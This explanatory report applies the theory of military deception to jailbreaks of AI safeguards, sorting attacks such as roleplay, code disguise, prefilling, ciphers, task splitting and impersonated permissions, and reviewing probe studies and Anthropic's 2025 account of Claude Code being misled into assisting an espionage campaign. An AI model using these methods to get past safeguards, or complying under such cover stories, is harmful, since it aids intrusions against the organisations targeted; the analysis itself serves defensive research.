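# What the theory of military deception predicts about attacks on AI safeguards

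## What is the theory of military deception, and what are AI safeguards?

Military deception means deliberately causing an enemy to misperceive something, so that the enemy acts to the deceiver's advantage. Armies have practised it since antiquity, but systematic study began only in the late 1960s, when a few American researchers started to collect cases and ask how deceptions work, why they usually work and what resists them. Their theory may also apply to attacks on AI safeguards, the measures companies use to try to stop their AI systems from giving dangerous help. Some users try to get that help anyway, often by disguising their requests.

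### The map in the armoured car

In late August 1942 the German field marshal Erwin Rommel was preparing to attack the British Eighth Army in the Egyptian desert. The British had guessed that he would break through in the south, where their line was thin, and then swing north behind them, as he had done at Gazala in May. They feared that he would swing wide around the Alam el Halfa ridge and cut them off from Alexandria. They much preferred a short swing, which would take his tanks over soft sand and up against prepared positions.

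The Eighth Army let the Germans capture an armoured car with a false map inside. It was a "going map", which shows drivers how easily vehicles can cross each stretch of ground. According to a footnote in the British commander's official despatch, printed in The London Gazette (1948), the map showed very bad going across the route the British wanted to keep the enemy off, and good going up to the crest of the ridge and along it. Barton Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, the book that founded the modern study of military deception, credits the idea to Brigadier Francis de Guingand, chief of staff to the Eighth Army's commander, Bernard Montgomery. On the afternoon of 31 August, the two German armoured divisions turned north early, crossed the soft ground and attacked the British tanks waiting near the western end of the ridge. The Germans withdrew at dusk.

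*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) provides the theory's standard terms for the parts of a deception, all of which appear in this case. De Guingand and the Eighth Army were the deceiver, and Rommel's command was the target. The armoured car was the channel, a route by which information reaches the target. The map was the signal, a planted piece of evidence that the deceiver hopes the target will fit into a larger picture. Feedback is whatever the deceiver learns about the target's reaction. At Alam el Halfa it came when the British saw the tanks turn. It was too late to change the map, but once they were sure of the short hook they could strengthen the ground in front of it.

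"Target" is a simplification, because the deceiver has to get a signal past several people. In the scheme of Daniel and colleagues, some people monitor the channels, analysts evaluate what comes in, and gatekeepers decide what to pass up to the commander, whom the deceiver ultimately wants to influence. A signal can fail anywhere along this path. It may get lost or garbled, or the target may misread or dismiss it. It also competes with everything else the target knows, which is one reason deceivers like to send several signals that confirm each other.

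### What counts as deception, and what counts as success

Daniel and Herbig, who wrote the opening essay of that report, define deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". Their definition starts with cover, the military term for secrecy and camouflage. Lying includes cover and also involves drawing attention to something false. Deception includes lying and also depends on the target's reaction, so someone whose false story convinces nobody has lied but has not deceived anyone.

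A deceiver can also mislead without stating a falsehood. *Deception 101* (Caddell 2004), a primer for the US Army War College, distinguishes fabrication, which presents false information as true, from manipulation, which presents true information out of context so that it misleads. Armies tend to fall back on manipulation when they have something too big to hide. For example, an army that cannot conceal a hundred thousand men near a border can call the gathering an exercise.

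According to Daniel and colleagues, a deceiver has three aims, each a means to the next: to shape what the target believes, to shape what the target does, and to gain from what the target does. They think a deception should be judged by whether the deceiver gains, although people often call it successful once the target believes the false story.

The going map shows how hard that test is to apply. The tanks did drive onto the soft sand, but it is less certain that they did so because of the map. The despatch relies on General von Thoma, whom the British captured that autumn, but Whaley notes that von Thoma did not arrive to take command until 20 September, almost three weeks after the attack. Whaley also cites two of Rommel's own staff officers, and complains that the military theorist Basil Liddell Hart and the British official historians dismissed the ruse without examining easily found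 German evidence. Still, the Germans had other reasons to cut the corner, since minefields had held them up for hours and they were short of petrol. The gain was also mixed. The British stopped the offensive and lost fewer men than the enemy (1,750 against 2,940), but they lost more tanks (68 against 51).

This uncertainty is typical, since historians can rarely establish what the target would have done without the deception. Daniel and colleagues point out that the most common deceptions reinforce a belief or enlarge a doubt that the target already has.

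Those two possibilities correspond to the two types of deception in the theory. An ambiguity-increasing deception, or A-type, leaves the target unsure which of several accounts is true, so that it waits or spreads its forces thin to cover every possibility. A misleading deception, or M-type, makes the target confident of one false account. Whaley had already described the difference with arithmetic. A defender who sees two equally plausible objectives, and has no other evidence, guesses right half the time. With three objectives the chance falls to a third, and with nine to a ninth. Each extra option takes the deceiver about as much effort to stage as the last, but reduces the defender's chances by less. It is more efficient to steer the defender toward a wrong guess, and the ideal is an enemy who is, in Whaley's words, "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

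The German preparations to invade the Soviet Union in June 1941 came close to that ideal. Germany passed off its build-up as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain, and Stalin expected an ultimatum before any attack. Most cases fall further from the ideal. Caddell classes the plans that made up Bodyguard, the Allied scheme that protected the Normandy landings of 1944, as misleading deceptions, but Daniel and colleagues find many ambiguity-increasing ones among them, because Bodyguard threatened landings from Scandinavia to the eastern Mediterranean. They suggest placing outcomes on a scale. Fortitude South, the part of Bodyguard that pointed to the Pas de Calais, would sit about three quarters of the way towards complete misdirection, since the Germans thought a landing at Calais most likely but kept troops along the rest of the coast.

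### Where the theory came from

In 1962 Roberta Wohlstetter explained the surprise at Pearl Harbor as a problem of signals and noise, in which analysts had received warnings but could tell them from the surrounding noise only afterwards. Whaley came to study deception while trying to repeat this analysis for the German attack on the Soviet Union, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1960s. Whaley found that the Germans had also supplied Stalin's analysts with a coherent false explanation. In *Stratagem* (1969), Whaley examined whether noise or deception better explained most surprise attacks and concluded, against expectation, that deception did.

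The method drew a good deal on Liddell Hart, who in 1929 compared a large number of campaigns and argued that direct attacks on the enemy's main army rarely decide a war. The idea that a commander should always threaten more than one objective also came from Liddell Hart. Whaley added the defender's view of the same situation, in which being surprised amounts to choosing wrongly among the objectives the defender can see.

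About a decade later, the Central Intelligence Agency's Office of Research and Development funded a group at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. The group began meeting in January 1979 and published seven essays in May 1980. Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig wrote the opening survey. Richards Heuer wrote on the mental habits that make people easy to deceive, and Theodore Sarbin on the psychology of counterdeception, which means detecting deception or limiting its harm. Other members applied organisation theory, communications theory and game theory to deception. Whaley and a consultancy, Mathematica, compiled maxims on deception for the same CIA office. *Battle of Wits* (Herbig and Daniel, 1981) then summarised the Monterey group's findings.

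In 1982 Whaley and the historian J. Bowyer Bell widened the theory to cover magicians, card cheats and animals, in a book later reissued as *Cheating and Deception*. The book divides every deception into hiding what is real and showing what is false, with three ways of doing each. Bell's introduction describes how unwelcome the subject was. Many people seemed to assume that studying deception meant recommending it, and Bell compares seeking funding to asking Washington to pay for research into the advantages of assassination. This may be partly why so few people have checked the theory. In 2007 Whaley could name three substantial analyses that built on *Stratagem*, but no real attempt to replicate it.

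### The battles behind the numbers

Almost every statistic in this literature derives from Whaley's collection of battles. *Stratagem* covers 168 battles from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968, in three groups. The main group, which Heuer cites, contains 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception, where "strategic" means that the outcome of a war or campaign was at stake. Another 47 are tactical examples, including the Alam el Halfa map. The remaining 53 are battles with neither surprise nor deception, which Whaley picked for contrast. By 1979, an enlarged version contained 232 battles from 20 wars, up to 1973.

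Whaley was careful to define deception by what the attacker intended and surprise by what the victim experienced, so that neither implies the other by definition. Whaley also warned readers that the collection is not a statistical sample. The tactical and contrast cases are selected examples "of uncertain typicality". The 68 strategic cases are meant to be a complete list for the wars in question, but they include only those Whaley found in published histories and memoirs. The collection is therefore a convenience sample, made up of the cases that were available rather than cases drawn at random.

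Two features of how Whaley selected cases probably make deception look more successful than it was. This is an inference from the rules Whaley describes, and *Stratagem* does not measure the effect. The first feature is how Whaley found the cases. Only six were already labelled as deceptions when they reached Whaley. About halfway through the work, Whaley adopted the rule of thumb of looking closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise. A search that starts from surprised victims will find successful deceptions more easily than failed ones.

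The other is the requirement that a case open a war, a campaign or a major battle. Suppose that armies plan 100 deceptions and 60 of them fool the target. Suppose also that in 30 of the 40 failures the attacking commander sees that the enemy is waiting and calls off the attack. That leaves 70 battles, and deception worked in 60 of them, so a researcher who counts battles will report a success rate of 86% when the true rate is 60%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Whaley did include a deception that led to no battle, the German pretence of still planning to invade Britain after September 1940. The tactical examples also include a failure, Montgomery's attack across the Sangro in November 1943, where an elaborate deception did not produce surprise but the attack went ahead. Failures that ended in a cancelled attack are the most likely to be missing.

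A more recent study suggests how much the selection of cases can matter. In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington drew 40 historical battles at random and found deception in 30 to 53% of operations, whereas earlier estimates had exceeded 80%. The study measured how often armies use deception, but not how often it succeeds, and no comparable random sample of success rates seems to exist. Whaley's well-known conclusion that deceivers almost always succeed is therefore best read as a claim about recorded operations, nearly all of them by forces of at least 5,000 men.

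### How developers guard an AI system in 2026

The AI systems in this report are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce text of their own. They now also write software and carry out long tasks. A model that has learned enough chemistry to help a student may also be able to help someone make a poison. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop the system from giving harmful help. Most large developers combine several.

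The oldest safeguard is refusal training. After a model has learned from general text, the developer trains it further on examples of requests and good responses, rewarding it for declining dangerous requests and for answering harmless ones that resemble them. The model learns a tendency to refuse, but it contains no list of forbidden topics that an engineer could inspect. It may not refuse a dangerous request if the form of the request is unlike anything in the training examples.

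Developers add classifiers, separate models that only score text for signs of harm. An input classifier scores what the user sends. An output classifier scores the answer, often while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off. Disguising a request works less well against an output classifier, because instructions for making a weapon look much the same whatever story the user told to get them, unless the user has also persuaded the model to disguise the answer. The developer chooses the score at which a classifier blocks text. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are legitimate requests that the safeguard wrongly blocks. These errors happen because legitimate and harmful requests can be very similar, as when a hospital toxicologist and a poisoner ask about the same poison.

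Developers can also look inside the model as it runs. While it processes text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A small detector called a probe can learn which patterns in the activations tend to accompany harmful requests. Probes add little computation, because they use activations the model has already produced. They may also detect what a request is about when its wording looks innocent.

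With account checks, the developer examines who is asking, using payment details, the record of earlier requests, and sometimes proof of identity. Requests that look harmless one at a time may look suspicious together. The developer can suspend an account, or give vetted professionals, such as security researchers, more freedom than the public gets. All of these outer layers depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it without the classifiers and account checks, and can also train it to stop refusing.

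A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI system to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, but a universal jailbreak works on nearly all forbidden requests in a domain, which makes it much more valuable to an attacker. Researchers usually measure the danger as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of forbidden requests in which the safeguard fails. They can also test how much a disguise matters by sending the same forbidden request hundreds of times with and without it, whereas historians can't rerun the battle of Alam el Halfa without the false map.

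People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, which defeats the developer's rules, but is usually the victim in a prompt injection. For example, someone might ask an AI assistant to summarise the day's email when one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The going map resembles prompt injection more closely, since the Germans found it themselves and believed it was genuine. Jailbreaks and prompt injection can overlap, for instance when a user uploads a document that contains a jailbreak. This report focuses on jailbreaks because they attack the safeguards themselves.

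### Matching the roles

No published work appears to apply the whole military theory to jailbreaks, so the matches below are inferences from the definitions, and several are doubtful.

| Military role | At Alam el Halfa | Counterpart in a jailbreak | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | De Guingand and the Eighth Army | The user, or a program that the user runs | Close |
| Commander, the final target | Rommel | The language model | Doubtful: it is unclear whether a model holds beliefs in the sense the theory needs |
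| Intelligence staff, the first target | German officers who examined the map | Classifiers, probes and the people who review accounts | Partial: a staff builds up a picture of its enemy over weeks, while many classifiers score one conversation at a time |
| Channel | The abandoned armoured car | The prompt, an uploaded file, the account record | Close, though an attacker may have only one or two channels |
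| Signal | The false map | The wording and framing of the request | Close |
| Feedback | The sight of the tanks turning north | The answer, the refusal or the block | Close |
| Loser | The German army, which was also the target | The developer, or the people whom the help endangers | Doubtful: the target and the loser are no longer the same |

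## Is a jailbreak really a deception?

The theory of deception covers an attack only if it works through a misperception. At Alam el Halfa, the false map was a deception, but the minefields and the petrol shortage were not, because they would have given even a commander who knew the ground perfectly a reason to turn early.

The same distinction applies to jailbreaks. A model may help with a harmful request because it mistakes the request for a harmless one, or it may register the harm and help anyway. Daniel and Herbig's definition suggests a test, though applying it to jailbreaks is an inference. An attack deceives a model if it makes the model misperceive the request, and if the model would have refused had it perceived the request correctly. The second condition is needed because a model that answers everything would have helped without the disguise. By this test, jailbreaks would not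 be deceptions if the harm registered as strongly inside models during successful jailbreaks as it does when they refuse an undisguised request.

### Two explanations from 2023

The best-known account of why jailbreaks work does not mention deception. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways safety training can fail. With "competing objectives", the attacker makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse, for example by imposing rules on the form of the answer that leave no room for a refusal. With "mismatched generalization", the attacker puts the request in a form, such as an encoding, that the model can read but that its safety training never covered. Attacks based on these ideas succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests tested on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of the time. When Wei and colleagues reversed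 the rules on the form of the answer, that attack failed on every request, so the content of the rules mattered.

A jailbreak that exploits competing objectives does not require a false belief, because the model may detect the harm and still comply if another objective outweighs refusal. One that exploits mismatched generalization could involve a false belief, if the model mistakes an encoded request for a harmless one. But the model might also detect the harm and fail to refuse because its training never linked that form of text to refusal. Wei and colleagues tested the models from the outside, so they could not tell these cases apart.

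Researchers still use the two categories, but they fit awkwardly with the military theory. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) both classify harmful requests with an educational pretext under competing objectives, although a false statement of purpose is an obvious deception in the military theory.

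Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, also doubt that gaps in safety training fully explain jailbreaks. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests on 20 open models. A strong jailbreak was more likely to transfer between two models if they represented ordinary, harmless prompts in similar ways. The team concluded that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent context. Researchers have to look inside the models to identify that flaw.

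### What models register when they comply

Probes, small detectors that read a model's activations, make this possible. Below, a model "registers" harm if its activations resemble those that undisguised harmful requests produce, whether or not the model is aware of the harm.

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same subject, then applied them to seven jailbreak methods on five open models. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and in Llama 2 the probes were almost 99% accurate from about the tenth layer on. Requests nested in a story or recast as code to complete scored as safe at every layer. Prompts that a program evolved or reworded until they worked scored as harmful by the final layers but still obtained answers.

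He and colleagues took this as evidence that jailbreaks deceive models to varying degrees. But their probes may have measured something else. The researchers took readings at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or part of a word), and later work suggests that the choice of token matters a great deal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared harmful requests that a model had accepted with ones it had refused. At the last token of the user's text, the model's internal representations of the two were similar. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, the accepted harmful requests resembled accepted harmless ones. The earlier position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues reported that the patterns for harmfulness and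 refusal in Llama 2 had a similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical.

They also changed the activations directly. They asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, and added either the harm pattern or the refusal pattern while the model was working. Adding the harm pattern changed the answer from no to yes, but the answer generally stayed no with the refusal pattern. In jailbreaks, the refusal pattern was weak overall, but the harm pattern remained strong for some methods.

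A probe at the end of the prompt may therefore detect a coming refusal rather than harm. That would fit the results in *JailbreakLens*, where the words that best matched two of the three types of probe included "Sure" at the safe end and "cannot" at the harmful end. If so, some jailbreaks may have scored as safe only because the model was about to comply.

Detectors can distinguish harmfulness from refusal, though not perfectly. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports a harmfulness detector for diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer over several passes instead of writing it word by word. The median score was 0.998 for harmful requests that the model complied with and 0.008 for harmless requests that it refused. A refusal detector would have scored the refused requests higher. Still, a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917, so the detector probably picks up some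 information about refusal too.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both patterns in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 under three families of attack. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal pattern but left the harm pattern intact. Disguising the request as code suppressed both, so the prompts looked much like harmless ones. Rewording the request suppressed the harm pattern but, oddly, not the refusal pattern. This would explain why the earlier probes scored reworded requests as harmful.

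By these measurements, code disguises and rewording meet the first condition of the test, and personas do not. But Chua and colleagues also measured the models as they wrote the first 32 tokens of their answers, and found that the harm pattern was strong for personas and rewording and weaker for code. Models that had misread the request therefore still represented the harm in their own answers, but continued writing them.

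This does not rule out deception, because a deception only has to last until the target has committed itself. But something other than the false impression must have kept the model going. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) identifies a likely cause in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The attack hid a key word in a simple code, and the model decoded it and began to answer before it had registered what the request was for. It continued partly because the mechanisms that keep its sentences grammatical and consistent pushed it to finish the sentence, and it refused at the start of the next one. The attack, which began as a deception, therefore continued as a kind of pressure. The preliminary notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) add that the model would comply if it registered the dangerous subject but not that the user wanted to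 make something, and would refuse once it registered both. That meets the second condition of the test, because correct perception brought the refusal back.

### Roleplay and the question of purpose

Roleplay is harder to classify. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote a harmless version of each of several hundred harmful requests and put both versions in the same four fictional settings. Across four open models, the settings cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 41–99% to 0–10%.

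To see what had changed inside the model, they averaged the activations for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless twins. Call this difference *r* for plain requests and *d* for requests inside a roleplay. Their score is (*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*), so 1 means the roleplay leaves the difference at full strength and 0 means it removes it. Where roleplay had overturned a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the point where the answer begins. The model still represented the harm, but this no longer had much influence on whether it refused.

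Chowdhury and colleagues then added the missing difference back at the start of the answer, and in the best settings the models refused every time. They built and tested this correction on the same requests, so that refusal rate is probably optimistic. For most of the models, the roleplay version also lacked a standard opening instruction that the plain version had, but the pattern was the same in Gemma 2, where the two versions did not differ in this way.

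The probes measure only whether the content is harmful, so their results don't show that roleplay does not deceive. The four settings presented the request as academic analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise or a historical case study. A model could correctly register that a question is about poison and still be wrong about who is asking and why, which is the error a cover story is meant to create. The probes would miss that error, so they probably undercount deceptions. A simple experiment would be to tell the model that the story is untrue and see whether it still answers.

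The story does seem to contribute to the attack's success. Adding it to the attack's instructions about the task and the form of the answer raised harmful compliance by 38 percentage points on average, and adding those instructions to the story raised it by 54. We can't tell from these averages whether the model believed the story or merely played along.

### Ruse, coercion and jamming

Other attacks work without giving the model a false belief about the request. The clearest example is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports that prefilling cut a small Qwen model's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harm probe's average score was 0.975 for the requests the model answered after prefilling and 0.966 for harmful requests it refused without the attack.

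The first of those numbers is less informative than it looks. The probe read the user's request, which the model processes before it reaches the supplied words, so the attack could not have changed the reading. A weaker version of the attack is more informative. The model refused 41 of 70 requests and answered the rest, and it was somewhat more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores. The harm signal evidently made refusal more likely, but the full-strength attack overrode it. Kwon found that the supplied words had the same effect on a version of the model without safety training, which suggests that prefilling exploits the ordinary tendency to continue a text.

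The evidence suggests sorting attacks into three groups, though one attack can belong to more than one. The grouping and the military counterparts are inferences.

| What the attack does | Military counterpart | Likely examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceives: the target takes the request for something else | Ruse | Code disguises, rewording, false claims about purpose | Chua and colleagues found a weaker harm signal for code and rewording; the probes do not cover false purposes |
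| Presses or overloads: the harm registers, but something outweighs it | Coercion | Prefilling, restrictive rules about the answer, part of the effect of roleplay | Good for prefilling, from Kwon; mixed for roleplay, from Chowdhury and colleagues |
| Disrupts: the attack interferes with processing and offers no false account | Jamming | Strings of characters that a program has optimised | Thin and partly contradictory |

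A model that detects a dangerous request but continues because it has already begun its answer has not misperceived anything. Like a bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint, it would not have been helped by better perception. "Coercion" is a loose label here, since nobody threatens the model.

Jamming floods a radio or radar with noise so the operator cannot receive a useful signal. It differs from ambiguity-increasing deception, which gives the target several plausible accounts to choose from. An optimised string of characters gives the model no account. Chowdhury and colleagues cite earlier work finding that such strings suppress the refusal pattern and redirect the attention of the components that produce it. But in Llama 2, He and colleagues found the main refusal component almost fully active under this attack, at 0.9997 of its normal level, while a component that promotes agreement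 rose from about zero to 0.98. That looks more like pressure than jamming, so better measurements may rule out this group.

The theory makes predictions only about ruses. If a warning fails to stop a prefilling attack, for example, the failure is not evidence about whether warnings help against deception. Most success rates in the jailbreak literature combine results from all three groups of attacks, so they are weak evidence for or against the theory.

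### Can a classifier have a false belief?

A sceptic might object that software has no beliefs, so nobody can deceive it. Zhao and colleagues answer this for language models by defining a model's belief about a request operationally, as the group of known requests whose activations most resemble that request's. A simple classifier may have nothing that qualifies as a belief.

Biologists faced the same difficulty with animals, and *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) adapts a definition from their research. Deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal from a sender, the sender benefits if the receiver responds as if the signal had its usual meaning, and that meaning is untrue on this occasion. The paper applies the definition to models that deceive others, but it works equally well when the machine is the target. Innocent wording usually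 means an innocent request, so a classifier that lets a harmful request through because of its innocent wording has been deceived in this sense, whether or not it believes anything. Bell and Whaley's theory, which already covered animals, loses little by adopting this definition.

The definition also distinguishes ruses from jamming, because an optimised string has no usual meaning for the attacker to exploit. Some definitions in AI research would not work here. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs in its recipients. This definition avoids questions about the deceiver's mind but still requires a recipient with beliefs, and the survey leaves out jailbreaks.

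### Can an attacker deceive without saying anything false?

Some attackers split a forbidden task into parts that look innocent and ask for them one at a time. Every request may be sincere and every statement true. Military deception theory allows for this, since Caddell's category of "manipulation" covers the use of true information out of context. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", which means misleading someone with technically true statements. An attacker who splits a task relies mainly on omission, because they don't reveal how the parts fit together.

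That answer works when the safeguard forms some view of what the user is trying to do. A model that follows a whole conversation and decides that the user is a student has reached a false conclusion from true information. The answer works less well for a classifier that scores each message alone and keeps no record. Such a classifier may score every message correctly, and the attacker bypasses it without distorting any view of the whole conversation, because it has none. Whaley might still count this as hiding, but scoring single messages more accurately would not stop it. The developer would have to make the safeguard consider the messages together.

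### One attack, several targets

An attack may also deceive one safeguard while coming closer to coercing another. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that reads the harm pattern in the model's own activations, and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. They tested both on prompts that had persuaded the model Qwen 2 to give harmful answers, and report that Latent Guard correctly identified 75% of them and Llama Guard 3 identified 17.8%. In most of these cases, then, Qwen 2 complied even though its activations marked the request as harmful, while Llama Guard 3 mistook the request for a safe one.

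Prefilling defeats the model's refusal but, as Kwon points out, cannot affect a monitor that reads only the user's request. An attacker who prefills the answer may still need a ruse to get the request past the monitor. Such a monitor can be less reliable on unfamiliar requests. Kwon's probe gave harmful requests an average score of 0.97 when their phrasing resembled its training examples, but only 0.49 when they came from another collection.

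## How do the ways of hiding and showing sort jailbreak strategies?

Attackers can deceive a safeguard in several ways, and each may leave different evidence for a defender. Bell and Whaley's 1982 book, *Cheating*, names three ways of hiding (masking, repackaging and dazzling) and three ways of showing (mimicking, inventing and decoying). Pappa and Dirie (2025) start from this scheme to design deceptions in computer security.

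The jailbreak families below come mostly from *Guarding the Guardrails* by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025). Matching them to the military categories is an inference, but it leads to a testable prediction. If the categories reflect real differences between attacks, attacks in the same category should leave similar traces, so a safeguard that catches one should catch the others more often than it catches attacks from different categories. No published study appears to have tested this.

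Bell and Whaley start from the idea that people recognise a thing by its characteristics. A deceiver conceals, alters or copies some of these, preferably as few as possible. A soldier who raises a hat on a stick to draw fire copies one characteristic of a man. A defender can still check the characteristics that the deceiver leaves alone. In one of the book's civilian cases, a Toronto family preserved a dead pensioner's thumb and used its print to endorse his monthly cheques. The fraud lasted for years, until canvassers on a routine door-to-door survey in 1979 looked for the pensioner himself.

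### Three ways of hiding

Masking makes the real thing invisible, usually by blending it into its background. Soviet submarines were noisy enough for American listeners to track, so the Soviets once sent one from Murmansk to Cuba directly under a merchant ship, whose noise covered the submarine's for some time. The closest jailbreak splits a forbidden task into requests that look harmless to the safeguard, but the requests build on each other and often come from the same account or group of accounts.

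Repackaging leaves a thing in view but disguises it as something else. A Q-boat was a warship disguised as a small freighter, which threw off its fake lifeboats or deckhouse once a target came close. In Korea, the Chinese army understated its strength by calling a corps a division and a division a regiment. Jailbreakers do something similar when they recast a request as fiction, a programming task or a scholarly question, so that the safeguard receives the request but misclassifies it.

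Repackaging can hide a dangerous request, but the attack succeeds only if the answer contains the dangerous material in a usable form, where an output classifier may find it. A Q-boat has the same weakness, since it must eventually open fire to be useful. Some answers reveal less than others. Chua and colleagues found a weaker harm pattern in answers to code disguises than in answers to reworded requests.

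Dazzling blurs something that the deceiver can't conceal because the target already knows about it. When General George Patton's Third Army turned north in 1944 to relieve Bastogne, the Germans would have learned from its radio traffic alone that it was moving. Patton's planners therefore sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which was real.

Bell and Whaley also count codes and ciphers as dazzling, because an eavesdropper can tell that someone is sending an important message but can't read it. The matching jailbreaks are encoded requests and requests full of altered characters. The safeguard can't determine what the text is asking for, but the text's strange form is a sign of an attack, since few ordinary users write in cipher. The attack also requires a model that can decode the message, so a defender could have a model decode it before judging it. A crude classifier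 might miss the cipher and score the text as harmless, in which case the attack works more like masking.

### Three ways of showing

According to Bell and Whaley, showing always hides something too, but its purpose is to make the target accept something false. Mimicking does this by copying characteristics of something that exists. In August 1914 the Germans attacked Liège with about 20,000 men, roughly as many as the Belgians had in the infantry screen around the fortress. The Germans drew these men from five corps and had each wear his own corps' patch, which suggested an army of about 150,000, and the Belgians withdrew the screen.

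A jailbreaker mimics by posing as someone with a good reason to ask, such as a doctor or a security researcher. Giarrusso and colleagues also describe "privilege escalation", in which the user's text imitates commands from an administrator or developer. In both cases the safeguard misidentifies the user. The trace is whatever the impostor failed to copy, such as a professional's account history or proof of identity.

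Inventing creates something that has no original. During the Second World War, the British gave a dead body the identity of an officer who had never existed, put false papers on it and let it wash ashore in Spain so that the Germans would learn about it. In a jailbreak, a user may invent a permission or a fact about the model's own past or condition. Giarrusso and colleagues describe users who claim that the model has already answered the same request, and others who tell it that somebody has removed its restrictions. The safeguard then operates on false information about its situation. Invented facts have no supporting records, so a developer can check the claim of an earlier answer by searching its logs, although the model usually can't.

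Decoying gives the target something else to look at. Bell and Whaley's standard example is a quarterback in American football who looks left and runs right. An army can do the same by threatening several routes and choosing one late, as Israeli commanders often did in the Sinai. Giarrusso and colleagues call the matching jailbreak family "distractor instructions". These surround a harmful request with harmless tasks, so the safeguard focuses on the wrong part. But the harmful request is still in the text, so a classifier that scores each part separately may find it.

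An attacker could also decoy the people who review accounts by sending crude attacks for them to catch while a careful one goes through. *A Taxonomy of Deception in Cyberspace* (Rowe, 2006) describes an equivalent attack on computer networks, in which someone floods a system with traffic to cover a quieter break-in. Rowe calls this a second-order deception because it works only if the defender recognises the first attack.

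| Category | Matching jailbreak family | What the safeguard gets wrong | Trace that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Splitting a task into innocent-looking requests | Whether anything unusual is going on | Links between requests and accounts |
| Repackaging | Recasting the request as fiction, code or scholarship | What kind of request it is | Harmful content in the answer |
| Dazzling | Ciphers and altered characters | What the text is asking for | The strange form of the text |
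| Mimicking | Posing as a professional, an administrator or the developer | Who is asking | An identity or account history that doesn't fit |
| Inventing | Made-up permissions, events or circumstances | What situation it is in | Missing records of the supposed facts |
| Decoying | Surrounding the request with harmless tasks | Which part of the request matters | The harmful part, which is still in the text |

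### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attackers combine these methods. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while the human operators mostly chose targets and approved the important steps.

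Claude's training should have made it refuse, so the operators had to get around that training. Anthropic's account is detailed enough to classify what they did, though the classification is an inference.

The attackers began by falsely claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. This is mimicking, because such firms exist and do break into computer systems with the owners' consent. According to Anthropic's shorter announcement, the attackers instead told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. That is closer to inventing, because it gives Claude a job that doesn't exist and a false belief about its own position. The attackers may have done both.

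The attackers also falsely presented the intrusions as defensive testing. This is repackaging, because only the description of the actions changed. Bell and Whaley give a very similar example. In October 1956, Israeli paratroopers seized the Mitla Pass in the opening move of the Sinai campaign, and General Moshe Dayan called the operation a "reprisal" raid to delay a full Egyptian counterattack.

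Finally, the attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, so dividing the work was a form of masking. Anthropic describes nothing that resembles dazzling or decoying.

It is less clear how much the masking hid. Anthropic reports that Claude carried out the jobs without access to the wider malicious context, but also that it kept track of operations over several days, created a hidden account on one victim's system and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. A security tester might create a hidden account to demonstrate a weakness, but would have little reason to sort a client's secrets that way. The cover story may therefore have mattered more than splitting up the work, or Claude may have detected the harm and continued anyway. Anthropic published no experiment that would distinguish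 between these explanations, such as giving Claude the same jobs without the cover story.

Masking should leave a pattern across many requests, and that kind of pattern exposed the campaign. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. (The announcement originally gave the rate as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.) Speed alone would not prove bad intent, since honest testers automate their work too. We also can't infer from one detected campaign how often such patterns are enough to expose an attack, because undetected campaigns produce no reports.

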